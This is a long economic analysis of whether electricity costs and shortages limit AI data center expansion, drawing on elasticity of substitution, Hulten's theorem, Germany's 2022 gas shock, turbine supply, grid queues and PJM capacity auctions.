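Here *s* is electricity's share of total cost, and η (eta) is the price elasticity of demand for compute, the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when compute becomes 1% more expensive. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily developers can replace electricity with other inputs. It is the percentage by which they cut their use of electricity relative to those inputs when its relative price rises by 1%. If σ is zero, developers must use electricity and the other inputs in fixed proportion.

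The first term covers people buying less compute. A 1% rise in the price of power raises the cost of compute by only *s* percent, so this term is tiny when the share is small. The second term covers developers producing the same compute with less electricity, and a small share does not reduce it. With a share of 7%, the weight on σ is 93%.

The table shows the percentage fall in electricity use for each 1% rise in its price if η is 1.5, a value chosen only for illustration. The right-hand column uses the 30% share that Dylan Patel thinks electricity could reach around 2035.

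| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Electricity is 7% of cost | Electricity is 30% of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 |

In the top two rows, the smaller share makes developers less sensitive to price, as Marshall argued, but in the bottom row it makes them slightly more sensitive. Under Hicks's rule, which Peirson (1988) states in general terms in *The Importance of Being Unimportant*, a smaller share makes demand less elastic if η is greater than σ, and more elastic if σ is greater than η. A small electricity bill therefore makes developers less sensitive to the price of electricity only if they would find it harder to replace electricity than their customers would find it to cut back on compute.

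Electricity does look harder to replace in AI. The owner of a finished data center can improve the cooling or run the chips more slowly, but the chips still need power. A company choosing its next chips has more freedom, since a GB200 does far more work per unit of electricity than an H100. But developers already buy the newest chips for other reasons, so higher power prices may not change their choice much. Developers could also save power with the direct-current system in the study by Newkirk and colleagues, which costs 18% less on average than the conventional solar system. A little under half of that saving comes from wasting less power on the way to the chips, and a similar amount comes from leaving out equipment. Marshall's conclusion probably holds for AI data centers because electricity is hard to replace, and its small share of costs would not have been enough on its own.

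Hicks's formula also treats electricity's share, *s*, as fixed. Chirinko and Mallick (2006) point out in *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand* that this is correct only when σ equals 1. When σ is lower, electricity's share rises with its price, which makes demand more sensitive to further increases. With no substitution, a tenfold increase in price raises the share from 7% to 43% and the response in the table from 0.11 to 0.64. Developers who barely respond to the first doubling of the price would therefore respond much more to later ones.

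The assumption that other inputs are available at a constant price is also doubtful while accelerators are scarce. Chirinko and Mallick give Hicks's full formula, which allows for limited supply. If the number of chips is fixed and σ is zero, the response to a small price rise falls from 0.11 to zero. Developers run every chip they can get, but when power becomes more expensive they can't pay as much for the chips, so the chipmaker absorbs the increase. Nvidia's margins are over 70%, so if it cut its prices to keep selling, power could become much more expensive before the total cost of compute rose.

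### What developers have paid so far

Developers do pay extra for power, but the published premiums are small compared with these ceilings. Dylan Patel says electricity generated on site almost always costs more than grid power, yet he expects it to supply about half of the data center capacity added towards the end of the decade. The Rabobank estimate in the previous section puts the extra cost at around a fifth. Paying that much to avoid the grid queue shows that a company values speed, but not that it would pay five times as much for power.

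The premium for fast equipment is harder to measure. Patel says that people who foresaw the power shortage between 2023 and 2025 reserved gas turbines from GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi, and can now charge "excess amounts" for them, but he gives no prices. He also says that a large part of Google's $180 billion of capital spending goes to early commitments, including deposits for turbines due in 2028 and 2029. Liu reports that xAI has installed eight generators made from aircraft engines in Mississippi, and quotes an analyst at the consultancy Rystad Energy who says the point is to get power quickly, regardless of cost or efficiency. The analyst's comment describes the industry's mood well, but the amount xAI paid would be better evidence of the premium.

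Nuclear contracts have the same problem. Newkirk and colleagues see developers' contracts with old or retired plants, and their construction of data centers next to existing ones, as a sign of how much developers value speed. They also note that only a limited number of idle reactors can be restarted. These deals show that developers want the power, but without the contract prices we can't tell how much they would pay for it.

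Rents for chips that already have power provide better numbers. If Cape Fear Advisors is right, customers pay two to four times as much per year for a deal of a few months as for one of five years or more. Part of that premium is for flexibility, since the short-term customer can leave and the owner then has to find another. The rest is for having compute now, and a shortage of any part of a working data center, whether power or chips, would raise it.

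Nobody seems to have measured σ or η for AI data centers, and two recent models of the electricity market assume how data centers respond to prices. *AI for AI* (2026) gives data centers and traditional customers separate demand curves in a simplified version of the Texas market, starting from an average wholesale price of $30 per MWh. *The Cheap Hours Don't Stay Cheap* (2026) simulates data centers that move their computing to wherever power is cheap and compares them with others that ignore the price. We can use these models to work out how a given response would affect the grid, but not to estimate how strongly real developers respond.

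*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) reports that American states that kept their average electricity prices relatively low gained more data center capacity than states where prices rose a lot. Virginia had the most growth, and its household prices rose about as much as average. California had the largest percentage increases and little growth relative to its existing demand. Land, taxes and permits also differ between states, so price may not be the main reason. Even if it is, a company that picks Virginia over California saves money without using any less electricity, so developers could easily care about price when choosing a state but hardly at all when deciding how much to build.

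## Why can an input that costs little still limit output?

When the supply of electricity is fixed, higher bids determine who gets it and how much its owner earns, but they don't produce more of it. The same is true of the gas turbines that AI companies could bid away from one another.

Suppose a region will have 1,000 MW of spare generating capacity next year, nobody can build more before then, and the plants cost $80 per MWh to run. Three AI companies want 500 MW each and would pay up to $300, $500 and $700 per MWh. In an auction, the price rises to $300, where the lowest bidder drops out and the other two companies split the power. Over a year at full output, the plants' owner earns about $1.9 billion above running costs.

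If AI then becomes twice as valuable and each company doubles its limit, the price rises to $600 and the owner's surplus to about $4.6 billion, but the same two companies still get 1,000 MW.

Economists call the owner's surplus a scarcity rent, meaning income above the cost of providing something, earned because it is scarce. In PJM's capacity auctions, the elevenfold rise in price was scarcity rent for existing plants whose costs hadn't changed. The rent rewards anyone who can build another plant, but it doesn't help anyone run chips until that plant is working.

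### Shadow prices

If a data center has enough chips to use 1,000 MW but its grid connection supplies only 800 MW, more chips would not increase its output, so power is the binding constraint. The shadow price of power is what one more unit would be worth to the user, regardless of its market price.

The site in Epoch AI's model must earn nearly $1,200 from each megawatt-hour to break even. If a fifth of its chips were idle for lack of power, electricity would limit its output, and another megawatt-hour would be worth that much even if the utility charged $83. One more GB200 would add no output, so its shadow price would be zero, even though the chip and its supporting equipment cost more than $50,000.

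Such a gap can last because regulators typically base a utility's tariff on its costs. In an ordinary market, companies with idle chips would bid up the price of power until it matched what the last megawatt-hour was worth to them. Under a cost-based tariff, the price needn't rise when more companies apply for connections, and the queue gets longer instead. A company at the back of a five-year queue can't buy any electricity at the tariff price this year. The 7% cost share uses a price of this kind, so it could stay at 7% however long the queue became.

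Unlike an auction, a queue also allocates power in order of application, so a warehouse that applied in March may get its connection before an AI company that applied in April and would have paid five times as much. Someone who owns a site with a working connection can still collect the scarcity rent by selling the site.

But the shadow price of grid power can't rise much above the cost of the next best source. If a developer can get on-site gas power just as soon for a fifth more, as in the Rabobank estimate, it has no reason to pay double for grid power.

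### When cost share is a good guide

There is a respectable reason to treat a small cost share as a sign of small importance. In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved that in an efficient economy, a small change in one industry's productivity changes total output in proportion to that industry's sales:

*d* log *Y* = λ × *d* log *A*

Here *A* is the industry's productivity, *Y* is total output, λ (lambda) is the industry's sales divided by GDP, and *d* log means a small percentage change. If electricity sales are 4% of GDP and power plants become 1% less productive, total output falls by about 0.04%. A similar rule applies to the supply of an input. If electricity is 7% of the cost of compute, cutting electricity by 1% cuts compute by about 0.07%.

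When companies can buy as much of an input as they want, they keep buying until the last unit is worth only what they pay for it, so losing that unit reduces the value of their output by its price. This holds only if the price equals the shadow price, which is what one more unit would be worth to the company. If companies have to queue for power and the tariff is a sixth of what power is worth to them, losing 1% of their electricity reduces their compute by 0.42%.

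Hulten's theorem also requires the change to be small. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, Baqaee and Farhi (2019) pointed out that Walmart and electricity production each had sales of about 4% of American GDP, so the theorem implies that equal shocks to the two should do equal damage. That is hard to believe for a large shock, because Walmart's customers could shop elsewhere but most businesses couldn't replace electricity. Lawrence Summers mocked such reasoning in a 2013 speech that Krebs (2023) quotes in *The Energy Crisis in Germany*. Summers imagined economists explaining that since electricity was only 4% of the economy, losing 80% of the electricity supply couldn't reduce output by more than 3%.

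Baqaee and Farhi showed that the error in Hulten's approximation depends on how the input's share changes. When something hard to replace becomes scarce, its price rises by a larger percentage than its quantity falls, so people spend a larger share of their money on it. Averaging the shares before and after the shock gives a much better estimate:

change in log output ≈ ½ (λ before + λ after) × change in log supply

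Baqaee and Farhi applied this to the oil shocks of the 1970s. Spending on crude oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979, while production fell about 13% below its trend. The estimated loss is 0.23% of world output using the 1972 share, and 0.61% using the average share of 4.7%. Even the larger figure is modest, although they left out several ways an oil shock can spread, such as people working or investing less.

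They also simulated 88 American industries and compared oil and gas with retail trade, which had a similar share of sales. A large negative shock to oil and gas did considerably more damage than one to retail, because almost every industry uses oil and gas and the economy can't easily shift resources into producing more. A positive shock to oil and gas helped less than one to retail. If electricity is like oil, a serious shortage could do AI a lot of harm even though a glut would do little for it.

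A hard-to-replace input can also become more important gradually. As other industries become more productive, the ones that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending and hold back overall productivity growth. Baqaee and Farhi calculated that American productivity would have grown by about 87% between 1948 and 2014 if each industry had kept its 1948 share of sales, but it actually grew by 68%. Electricity's 7% share of compute costs could rise similarly if chips keep improving much faster than the power supply.

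### Losing half the electricity

To see how much depends on substitution, suppose a data center loses half its electricity and keeps all its chips. Economists often model such cases with a constant-elasticity production function:

*Y* = [*s* *E*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − *s*) *X*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

*Y* is compute, *E* is electricity and *X* is everything else, each measured relative to its starting level, so they all begin at 1. Electricity's starting share of the cost, *s*, is 0.07, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 1, the formula becomes *E*^*s* × *X*^(1−*s*). When σ is zero, *Y* equals the smaller of *E* and *X*.

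With σ at 0.5, the inner exponent is −1. Halving the electricity raises the bracket to 0.07 × 2 + 0.93 = 1.07, so output falls to 1 ÷ 1.07, a drop of 6.5%. With σ at 0.1, the exponent is −9, so halving the electricity multiplies its term by 512 and output falls by a third.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Fall in output | Value of one more MWh, compared with before | Electricity's share of the value of output |
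|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.9 times | 7% |
| 0.5 | 6.5% | 3.5 times | 13% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 13 times | 55% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 19 times | 97% |
| 0 | 50% | 14 times | 100% |

The third column is the shadow price, assuming compute sells for the same price as before. It is highest at an elasticity above zero because chips that can adapt a little get more out of each megawatt-hour. At zero elasticity, it is 14 times the starting price of $83, or nearly $1,200, the same as at the site with idle chips.

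A more realistic worry than losing half of AI's electricity is that the number of chips doubles while the power supply stays the same. Output would double if every input doubled, but if only the chips did, the formula implies that it would rise by 87% if σ were 0.5, by 34% if σ were 0.1, and not at all if σ were zero.

Smaller shortages do far less damage. At an elasticity of 0.1, losing 10% of the electricity lowers output by only 1.2%, and losing 20% lowers it by 4%. So someone can think electricity is very hard to replace and still expect a moderate shortage to reduce output only slightly.

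### Which elasticity fits a data center?

We have no measurements of σ for AI, so the best available guide is what operators could physically do if their electricity were cut. They can't change the chips or the building within weeks. If they respond to a 50% cut by switching off half of a set of identical chips, they lose half their output, as they would if σ were zero.

They would do better to run all the chips more slowly. A slower chip can run at a lower voltage, and in the ideal case its power use falls with the cube of its speed. Half the power would then give 79% of the speed, a loss of 21%, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.17. But a data center also powers memory, networking and other equipment that may not slow down. If that equipment originally used a third of the power, the chips are left with a quarter of what they had, and output falls by 37%, which corresponds to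 an elasticity of about 0.08. The real loss could be larger because voltage can only go so low, though work that is often held up waiting for data from memory would slow down less. For a large cut lasting a few weeks, an elasticity of 0.1 seems a reasonable guess.

Over months, a company can respond to a power shortage by retiring its oldest chips. Suppose half its power goes to old chips and half to new ones that do four times as much work per megawatt-hour. If it loses half its power and switches off the old chips, its output falls by only a fifth. If the shortage is at the site with the new chips, the company has to move them to the old chips' site to keep them running, and the cooling there may need an upgrade.

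Over years, developers can buy extra chips and run each of them more slowly. Under the ideal cube rule, 41% more chips running at 71% of their normal speed would do the same work with half the power. The savings would be smaller in practice, but an elasticity of 0.5 or more seems plausible for companies that can choose their hardware to suit expensive power. But if chips are scarce too, using more of them to save electricity only shifts the shortage from power to chips.

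More efficient chips also let AI grow on a fixed power supply. But developers would buy most of these chips even without a power shortage, so only the extra power saved because of a shortage counts as substitution. A developer with Nvidia's newest chips but too little power still loses the work that more of those chips could have done.

Estimates for energy in general also show that people adapt much more when they have time. *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of several hundred studies in which the average elasticity is about 0.22 within a year and 0.58 over longer periods. In the example of the halved supply, those values would mean losses of about 15% and 6%. The figures are only a rough guide to data centers because they come from households and ordinary factories. Bachmann and colleagues used them to make a forecast that was soon tested.

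### Germany without Russian gas

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany bought about 55% of its natural gas from Russia. Less than two weeks after the invasion, Bachmann and colleagues estimated that ending all Russian energy imports would lower German GDP by 0.5–3% in the short run. Their most pessimistic calculation assumed 30% less gas and an elasticity of only 0.1, and gave a GDP loss of 2.2%. Their detailed model of supply chains and trade gave a loss of 0.2–0.3%.

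Many people thought this was reckless. The head of the chemicals company BASF asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" Olaf Scholz, then chancellor, said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on such models. Studies paid for by unions and business groups estimated the loss at 6–12%. The critics mainly feared a cascade, in which a lack of gas would stop the production of glass, then of bottles, and then of medicines. In effect, they assumed an elasticity close to zero at every step.

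Germany decided against an embargo, but Russia cut deliveries sharply in June 2022 and stopped the flow through its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) compared the outcome with the forecasts. Moll and Schularick had worked on the original estimate, so they were evaluating their own work, but the main figures are official statistics. From July 2022 to March 2023, Germany used 20% less gas than in the same months of 2019–2021, and industry used 26% less. With zero substitution, industrial production should also have fallen by about 26%. Production in energy-intensive industries fell by close to 20%, but the rest of industry declined only slightly. GDP grew by almost 2% in 2022 as a whole, although it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated.

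Substitution was easier than critics had feared partly because the economy had options that individual factories lacked. BASF needed gas to make ammonia in Germany, so it made less there, produced more at its plants abroad and bought some from other companies. Its customers could use ammonia made elsewhere. Some glassmakers switched their furnaces to oil, which they could do in a few months but not overnight. Households turned down their heating. Moll and colleagues think industry leaders were often right that their own processes couldn't do without gas, but wrong to assume that the same was true of the whole economy.

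When an input's share is small, even slight substitution also greatly reduces the output lost in a shortage. Gas was about 1% of German spending. In the simple production function that Moll and colleagues use, a 20% cut in gas lowers output by 20% if the elasticity of substitution is zero, but by only 2.7% if it is 0.05.

High gas prices gave everyone a reason to adapt. Tarek Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, emphasized that forecasts of this kind assume governments preserve this incentive. Germany largely did so by paying households and companies based on their past gas use rather than capping the price, so they still saved the full market price of each unit of gas they didn't use.

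Krebs, one of the main critics, disputes the optimistic account. He compares GDP with spring 2022 forecasts, which predicted a strong rebound from the pandemic, and finds a loss of 4.3% over a year. Real wages fell by 4% in 2022, the largest drop since records began in 1950. He also cites an analysis by German research institutes, which attribute two-thirds of industry's gas savings to lower production and the rest to other fuels or greater efficiency. In the same analysis, they attribute about a third of the country's total fall in gas use in 2022 to milder weather.

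Krebs is right that growth alone doesn't show the shock did little damage. His figure of a 4.3% loss is above the top of the original forecast, although it includes everything else that went wrong after the invasion, such as uncertainty and higher interest rates. Moll and colleagues acknowledge that their biggest omission was the effect of high energy prices on consumer spending. But lower production in gas-intensive industries doesn't prove that substitution failed, because imports could replace what those industries stopped making. Even a 4.3% loss is much smaller than a country using 20% less gas would have suffered if output required gas in fixed proportion.

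Krebs also argues that Germany avoided the worst case, for which he had estimated losses of 5–12%, through luck and government decisions, including continuing to buy Russian gas until August. Moll and colleagues reply that Germany imported about 100 TWh of Russian gas from April to August and ended the winter with about 160 TWh in storage. With the same consumption and an April cutoff, its storage would still have been about a quarter full. This is fairly convincing for that winter, though a colder one would have left less gas.

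The German case strongly supports the view that AI can cope with expensive or scarce power. Experts who knew the machinery greatly overestimated the damage a shortage would do, and engineers who insist that a data center needs every megawatt could be making the same mistake. AI companies can move work between sites, postpone the least valuable jobs and send work to countries with spare electricity, much as BASF did with ammonia.

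The estimated loss is larger for AI, however, because electricity accounts for 7% of the cost of compute, compared with 1% for gas in Germany. With the same 20% cut and the same elasticity of 0.05, output would fall by about 9% instead of 2.7%. Larger shortages would do much more damage. By the same formula, losing half its gas would have reduced even Germany's output by more than a third.

Germany also got extra imports from other countries, equal to about a third of its earlier gas consumption. Some of this was liquefied gas that Europe diverted from other buyers by offering extremely high prices. Germany could outbid others because it was only one customer in a much larger market. The AI industry is in a similar position. Data centers use only a small share of American electricity, so the industry could in principle get far more power by paying other users to give some up. But a factory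 that could easily do without its electricity for a year has little reason to do so if it pays a regulated tariff and cannot sell its grid connection to an AI company.

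## How much extra power can money buy, and how soon?

Outbidding other users can get AI companies only some of the power they need. If AI keeps growing, somebody has to build more power plants or get more out of the existing ones. The most complete case that developers' money will make this happen in time is Epoch AI's December 2025 tally of where American data centers could get their power. Epoch expects AI to need 30–80 GW in the United States by 2030, but it tested a higher figure, 100 GW. That is four times California's average use and about 10% of the country's peak generating capacity. Adding it over four or five years would mean growth of 2–3% a year, a rate last reached around the 1980s.

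American power supply has been flat for decades. Epoch AI's researchers attribute this to weak demand, though many people take it as proof that the country can't build. Real electricity prices hardly changed over 20 years, but they should have risen if customers had wanted more power than utilities could supply. That is a good point about the past, but a long lull can also leave an industry unprepared. Arshad reports that Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, says utilities "got out of practice on building new infrastructure".

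### Adding up the gigawatts

Three companies make about 85% of the world's gas turbines. GE Vernova plans to build 20 GW a year by 2026 and 24 GW by 2028. Siemens could make 17 GW a year in 2024 and aims for more than 30 GW by 2028. Mitsubishi Heavy plans to double its output in two years. GE Vernova and Siemens alone would produce a total of over 200 GW by 2030, twice what Epoch AI assumes American AI will need.

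But those turbines go to customers all over the world. American customers provided roughly 20–40% of each company's revenue in 2024. If they bought the same share of 200 GW, they would get 40–80 GW. Grid planners count on only about 80% of a gas plant's capacity at peak demand, which leaves 32–64 GW for all American uses, including AI. Epoch AI responds that AI companies could buy many of the turbines that other customers have ordered. AI accounts for about 65% of Siemens' most recent orders, though GE Vernova describes AI's share of its backlog as small.

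Epoch AI discounts solar power much more heavily. The US installed 40 GW of panels in 2024, and five more years at that rate would add 200 GW, but Epoch AI counts only a fifth of this as power that data centers could use. American factories can already make more panels than the country installs, so the limits on solar are installation, permits and grid connections.

The largest item in the tally is spare capacity on the existing grid, which requires no new power plants. Utilities build the grid for the hottest and coldest days, so much of it sits idle the rest of the time. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that the grid could supply another 76 GW of data centers if the data centers cut their electricity use by 0.25% over the year. A 1% cut would make room for 126 GW.

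The Duke study projects partial power cuts spread over about 85 hours a year, with an average reduction of roughly a quarter, rather than the 22 hours without power that people often describe. Even if output fell in proportion, a data center would lose only about 0.25% of its yearly computing.

| Source of power | Starting figure | Adjustment | What remains by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | Over 200 GW worldwide | American share of sales, reliability at peak | 32–64 GW for all uses |
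| Solar panels | 200 GW | Epoch AI's fivefold cut | 40 GW |
| Data centers that cut demand at peak | 76 GW | None | Up to 76 GW |

New gas and solar therefore come to 72–104 GW, and AI would need nearly all of it to reach 100 GW. Supply would comfortably exceed that only if data centers also become flexible, or if AI companies take a much larger share of the world's turbines. Epoch AI says that the Duke estimate may be too optimistic and that nobody knows how demand cuts would work on anything like this scale. Some forecasts put AI's needs at around 250 GW, which Epoch considers possible but unlikely.

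The tally gives only indirect support to their forecast that shortages will add months, not years, to construction times, because it shows how much power could exist by 2030, not how long any project would wait. It also covers the whole country, while a very large training run might need 4–16 GW in one place. Epoch AI suggests companies could split such a run between sites.

Dylan Patel is more optimistic about the existing grid. He thinks enough batteries and rarely used backup plants could free about 20% of it, or 200 GW, for data centers, though he says the regulatory side "is not easy".

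Whether more money helps, and how quickly, depends on what a developer is waiting for. Developers can get some equipment quickly by paying more. Building new factories and training workers takes years as well as money. A developer can't simply buy an earlier place in the grid queue or the consent of a town's voters.

### Paying more for faster equipment

The options for on-site generation show how much sooner a developer can get power by paying more. The waits below are typical for one project and would lengthen if everyone ordered the same machines.

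| Source | Cost | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented gas generators | Far above grid power | Months |
| Small gas turbines derived from jet engines | Often over 50% more than a large gas plant | 18–24 months |
| Off-grid solar panels and batteries | About 27 cents per kWh in West Texas | About 2 years |
| Large combined-cycle gas plant | About $1,500 per kilowatt | 36–48 months |
| Grid connection | Usually the cheapest | 2.5–5 years |

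Choosing the small turbines over the large plant saves 18 to 24 months, but the equipment costs 50% more. That is an extra $1.05 billion for the 1,400 MW that the site in Epoch AI's cost model needs at its peak. Spread over the life of the equipment, it adds about 1.6% to the yearly cost of compute, plus the cost of burning more fuel, which most developers would readily pay to get power sooner.

Data center developers can also choose from many other machines. Dylan Patel's firm tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment with hundreds of gigawatts of orders from data centers. About ten companies make piston engines similar to those in trucks, and some have spare capacity because car production is falling. Nebius, a cloud company, is using ship engines to power a Microsoft data center in New Jersey. Bloom Energy sells fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas without burning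 it, and can expand production quickly. When Dwarkesh Patel brought up Musk's point that turbine blades had sold out beyond 2030, Dylan Patel replied that it was fine to generate power less efficiently.

He expects each of these technologies to supply tens of gigawatts. The insurance broker Howden is more doubtful about how much on-site power can supply. It calculated that if data centers keep growing at current rates without taking a larger share of the grid, they would have to get about 110 GW from other sources by 2030, and it thinks they are unlikely to do so.

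xAI's first Memphis site shows how a developer can use expensive power as a bridge. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) reports that the site could draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened, so xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines. It planned to keep them for emergencies once the utility had upgraded the connection.

### Factories and electricians

In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay on the AI buildout, Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean asked what would happen if AI companies paid turbine makers double. The three largest makers expect to earn about $100 billion over five years from around 100 GW of gas turbines, and together they invest about $5 billion a year across all their divisions. Doubling the price would bring in another $100 billion, enough to cover 20 years of that investment.

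AI companies could easily afford to pay double the price. That would add about $1,000 per kilowatt, or $1.4 billion for our 1 GW site, and raise the yearly cost of compute by roughly 2%.

The manufacturers have good reason to be careful, though. At ordinary profit margins, a new turbine factory pays for itself only if demand lasts 10 to 30 years. In the early 2000s, manufacturers expanded because electricity demand seemed about to soar. It didn't, and the unused factories nearly bankrupted them. Patel and Dean suggest paying them such high margins that a new factory would recover its cost in a couple of years, even if the AI boom then ended.

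This would probably work if the contracts required expansion. Otherwise, a manufacturer that is paid double for turbines it already planned to make can keep the money without adding capacity. An AI company that pays for a new factory may also benefit its rivals unless it secures the output for itself. So far, manufacturers are expanding at a moderate pace. GE Vernova's plans imply 20% more output between 2026 and 2028, and Siemens expects growth of about 75% over the four years to 2028.

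The essay's figure of 100 GW is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that two of the same three companies will make over 200 GW of turbines in about the same period. Both figures come from the companies' plans or forecasts, so the difference is a reason to treat any turbine total as approximate.

The workforce may be harder to expand than factories. About 5,000 people worked on the 1.2 GW Stargate site in Abilene, and at that rate building 100 GW all at once would take 417,000. If each site takes two years and developers spread the construction over five, around 167,000 people would be working at any one time. The United States has 800,000 electricians and eight million construction workers, although many of the construction workers would need training to work on high-voltage equipment.

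Dylan Patel calls labor a "humongous constraint" and expects electricians' wages to double or triple again. He thinks companies will bring in skilled workers from Europe and have factories in Asia assemble whole sections of a data center, so crews on site have fewer cables and pipes to connect. This would save a lot of American labor, but the factories and shipping arrangements take time to set up.

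Electrical transformers and transmission lines are also in short supply. In *Out of Thin Air*, an essay in his AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball doubts that manufacturers will fully resolve these shortages within the next few years.

### The queue for the grid

Before a large power plant or data center connects to the grid, the grid operator simulates what would happen at peak demand. If the new connection would overload any lines or equipment, the operator estimates the cost of upgrades and the developer decides whether to go ahead. A second study then covers the physical connection and produces another cost estimate. After that, the two sides sign an agreement, and the utility can begin the upgrades.

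The median power plant spent less than 20 months in the interconnection queue in 2005 and 55 months by 2023, according to Works in Progress. Much of that wait is paperwork. For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from the first request to the agreement was 34 months.

Data centers have a similar queue of their own. In October 2025, data centers seeking to connect to ERCOT, the grid that serves most of Texas, added up to 143.5 GW. The grid's record demand was 85.9 GW. Most of the proposed data centers will probably never be built. Applying is cheap, so developers apply before they have customers and sometimes request several locations for one project. Of the power plants and other projects that have asked to connect since 2000, 72% eventually withdrew.

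Each withdrawal can delay the projects behind it. If a project that was going to pay for a new line drops out, the operator may have to repeat later studies that assumed the line would exist. The upgrade bill for one 242 MW wind farm rose from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm was running.

The magazine proposes letting applicants bid each year for places in a faster group. AI companies would like this because they could outbid almost anyone. Bidding would also discourage speculative applications. But winners would still have to wait for crews to build any lines they needed.

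Texas connects power plants faster because its grid operator, ERCOT, lets them connect before the upgrades are complete, provided they shut down when the lines are full. Between December 2020 and September 2025, Texas's maximum solar output rose from 4 GW to almost 30 GW. Batteries grew from almost nothing to 8.6 GW over about the same period, because power had become cheap at midday and remained expensive in the evening. This is good evidence that high prices increase supply when new plants can connect.

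A data center could make a similar deal by agreeing to use less power at peak times. Ball points out that utilities have usually rewarded such cuts with lower bills, which matter little to AI companies. He suggests offering them an earlier connection instead. Because electricity is a small share of a data center's costs, the power problem is harder to solve with prices. A discount that would persuade a steel mill to cut its demand would not persuade the operator of a data center full of GB200s.

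Grid planners need to believe that the data center will cut back. In CSIS's *Power Access for AI*, Arushi Sharma Frank explains that planners assume every large customer will draw full power at the same time, and have no reliable way to verify or enforce promises to do otherwise. She proposes contracts and automatic controls that would let planners check. Frank has an interest in the idea because she advises Emerald AI, which is working with data center companies on this kind of flexibility, but her diagnosis matches Ball's. Federal regulators have since approved interruptible service for large users in SPP, a grid in the central United States, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*.

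### High prices without enough new plants

PJM is a less encouraging case. Its electricity suppliers paid $14.7 billion in the 2025 capacity auction for power plants' promises to be available, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier. *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the price reached its legal limit while the shortage of reserves grew. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy told Howland that "the current system doesn't work to bring online new capacity".

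The auction doesn't prove that money can't buy more power, because the cap kept the price from rising further and a large gas plant ordered when prices first jumped wouldn't be ready yet. PJM also has the slowest interconnection queue of the American grids. Works in Progress cites an estimate that the 2025 auction would have cost 63% less if 30% of the renewable projects stuck in that queue for five years or more had been connected. Developers already wanted to build those projects before the price rose, but they mainly needed permission to connect, which the higher price didn't provide.

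Other customers on the grid also pay more. Wholesale power in PJM cost an average of $136.53 per MWh in the first quarter of 2026, up 76% from a year earlier. Bloomberg's *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (2026) attributed the increase to "rampant demand from data centers".

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics (2026), reported in slides on the first half of 2026 that total wholesale costs had risen by 50%. Capacity costs had tripled but still made up only 17% of the total. Those percentages imply that capacity accounts for about a third of the increase. Energy prices account for most of the rest.

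Utility Dive (2026) reported that the monitor attributed $10.48 per MWh, or 9% of the wholesale price, to data centers. That is about a quarter of the increase. The figure includes only their effect on capacity payments, not any effect on energy prices or transmission costs, so their full contribution is probably larger.

Marcellus Drilling News' *Grid Congestion, Not Gas, Drove Biggest Slice of PJM Price Spike* (2026) draws a different lesson from the monitor's report. Congestion occurs when full power lines keep cheap power from reaching customers, so more expensive local plants have to run. The newsletter serves the gas industry and has an obvious reason to prefer this explanation to one about gas prices. Data centers may still be partly to blame, because a large new customer in a congested area can make the congestion worse.

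Data centers accounted for $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in capacity charges from PJM's last four auctions, or nearly half (Howland, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*, 2026). Part of this comes from data centers that don't exist yet, because PJM buys capacity to meet forecast demand. Households can therefore end up paying for capacity for a project that its developer later cancels. In November 2026, consumer advocates and PJM's market monitor urged PJM to postpone its December auction until it removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, 2026).

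Price increases elsewhere vary a lot by location. In a *Nature Energy* study that Arshad describes, Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated that data centers raised 2025 wholesale prices by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and almost 17% around Dallas. They also found that data centers on four grids paid only $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs associated with their growth.

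Developers could afford to pay the missing $5.1 billion, which is about a tenth of what Jensen Huang says a single 1 GW site costs. Paying it should therefore reduce some of the public anger over bills, if regulators can agree on who owes what.

### New rules and hostile voters

In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power markets, began pushing grid operators to change their rules. It found that the major operators' procedures for connecting large users appeared inadequate for data centers. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC will impose its own solutions if the operators fail to fix these procedures (Howland 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin 2026) reports that the decision fell short of what the Trump administration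 wanted.

Changing the rules has been difficult. PJM wanted to be able to cut off large users that hadn't arranged matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and seemed discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). On 16 November, PJM proposed studying new power plants and large users together in a single one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). If FERC approves this and PJM keeps to the schedule, the process would be much shorter than the 34 months that power plants typically needed to reach an agreement, though the utility would still have to build the upgrades afterwards.

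Many states now have special electricity rates for large users, and some require data centers to supply their own power. That requirement protects other customers from part of the cost, but it makes more developers compete for the same turbines and adds sources of air pollution that need permits.

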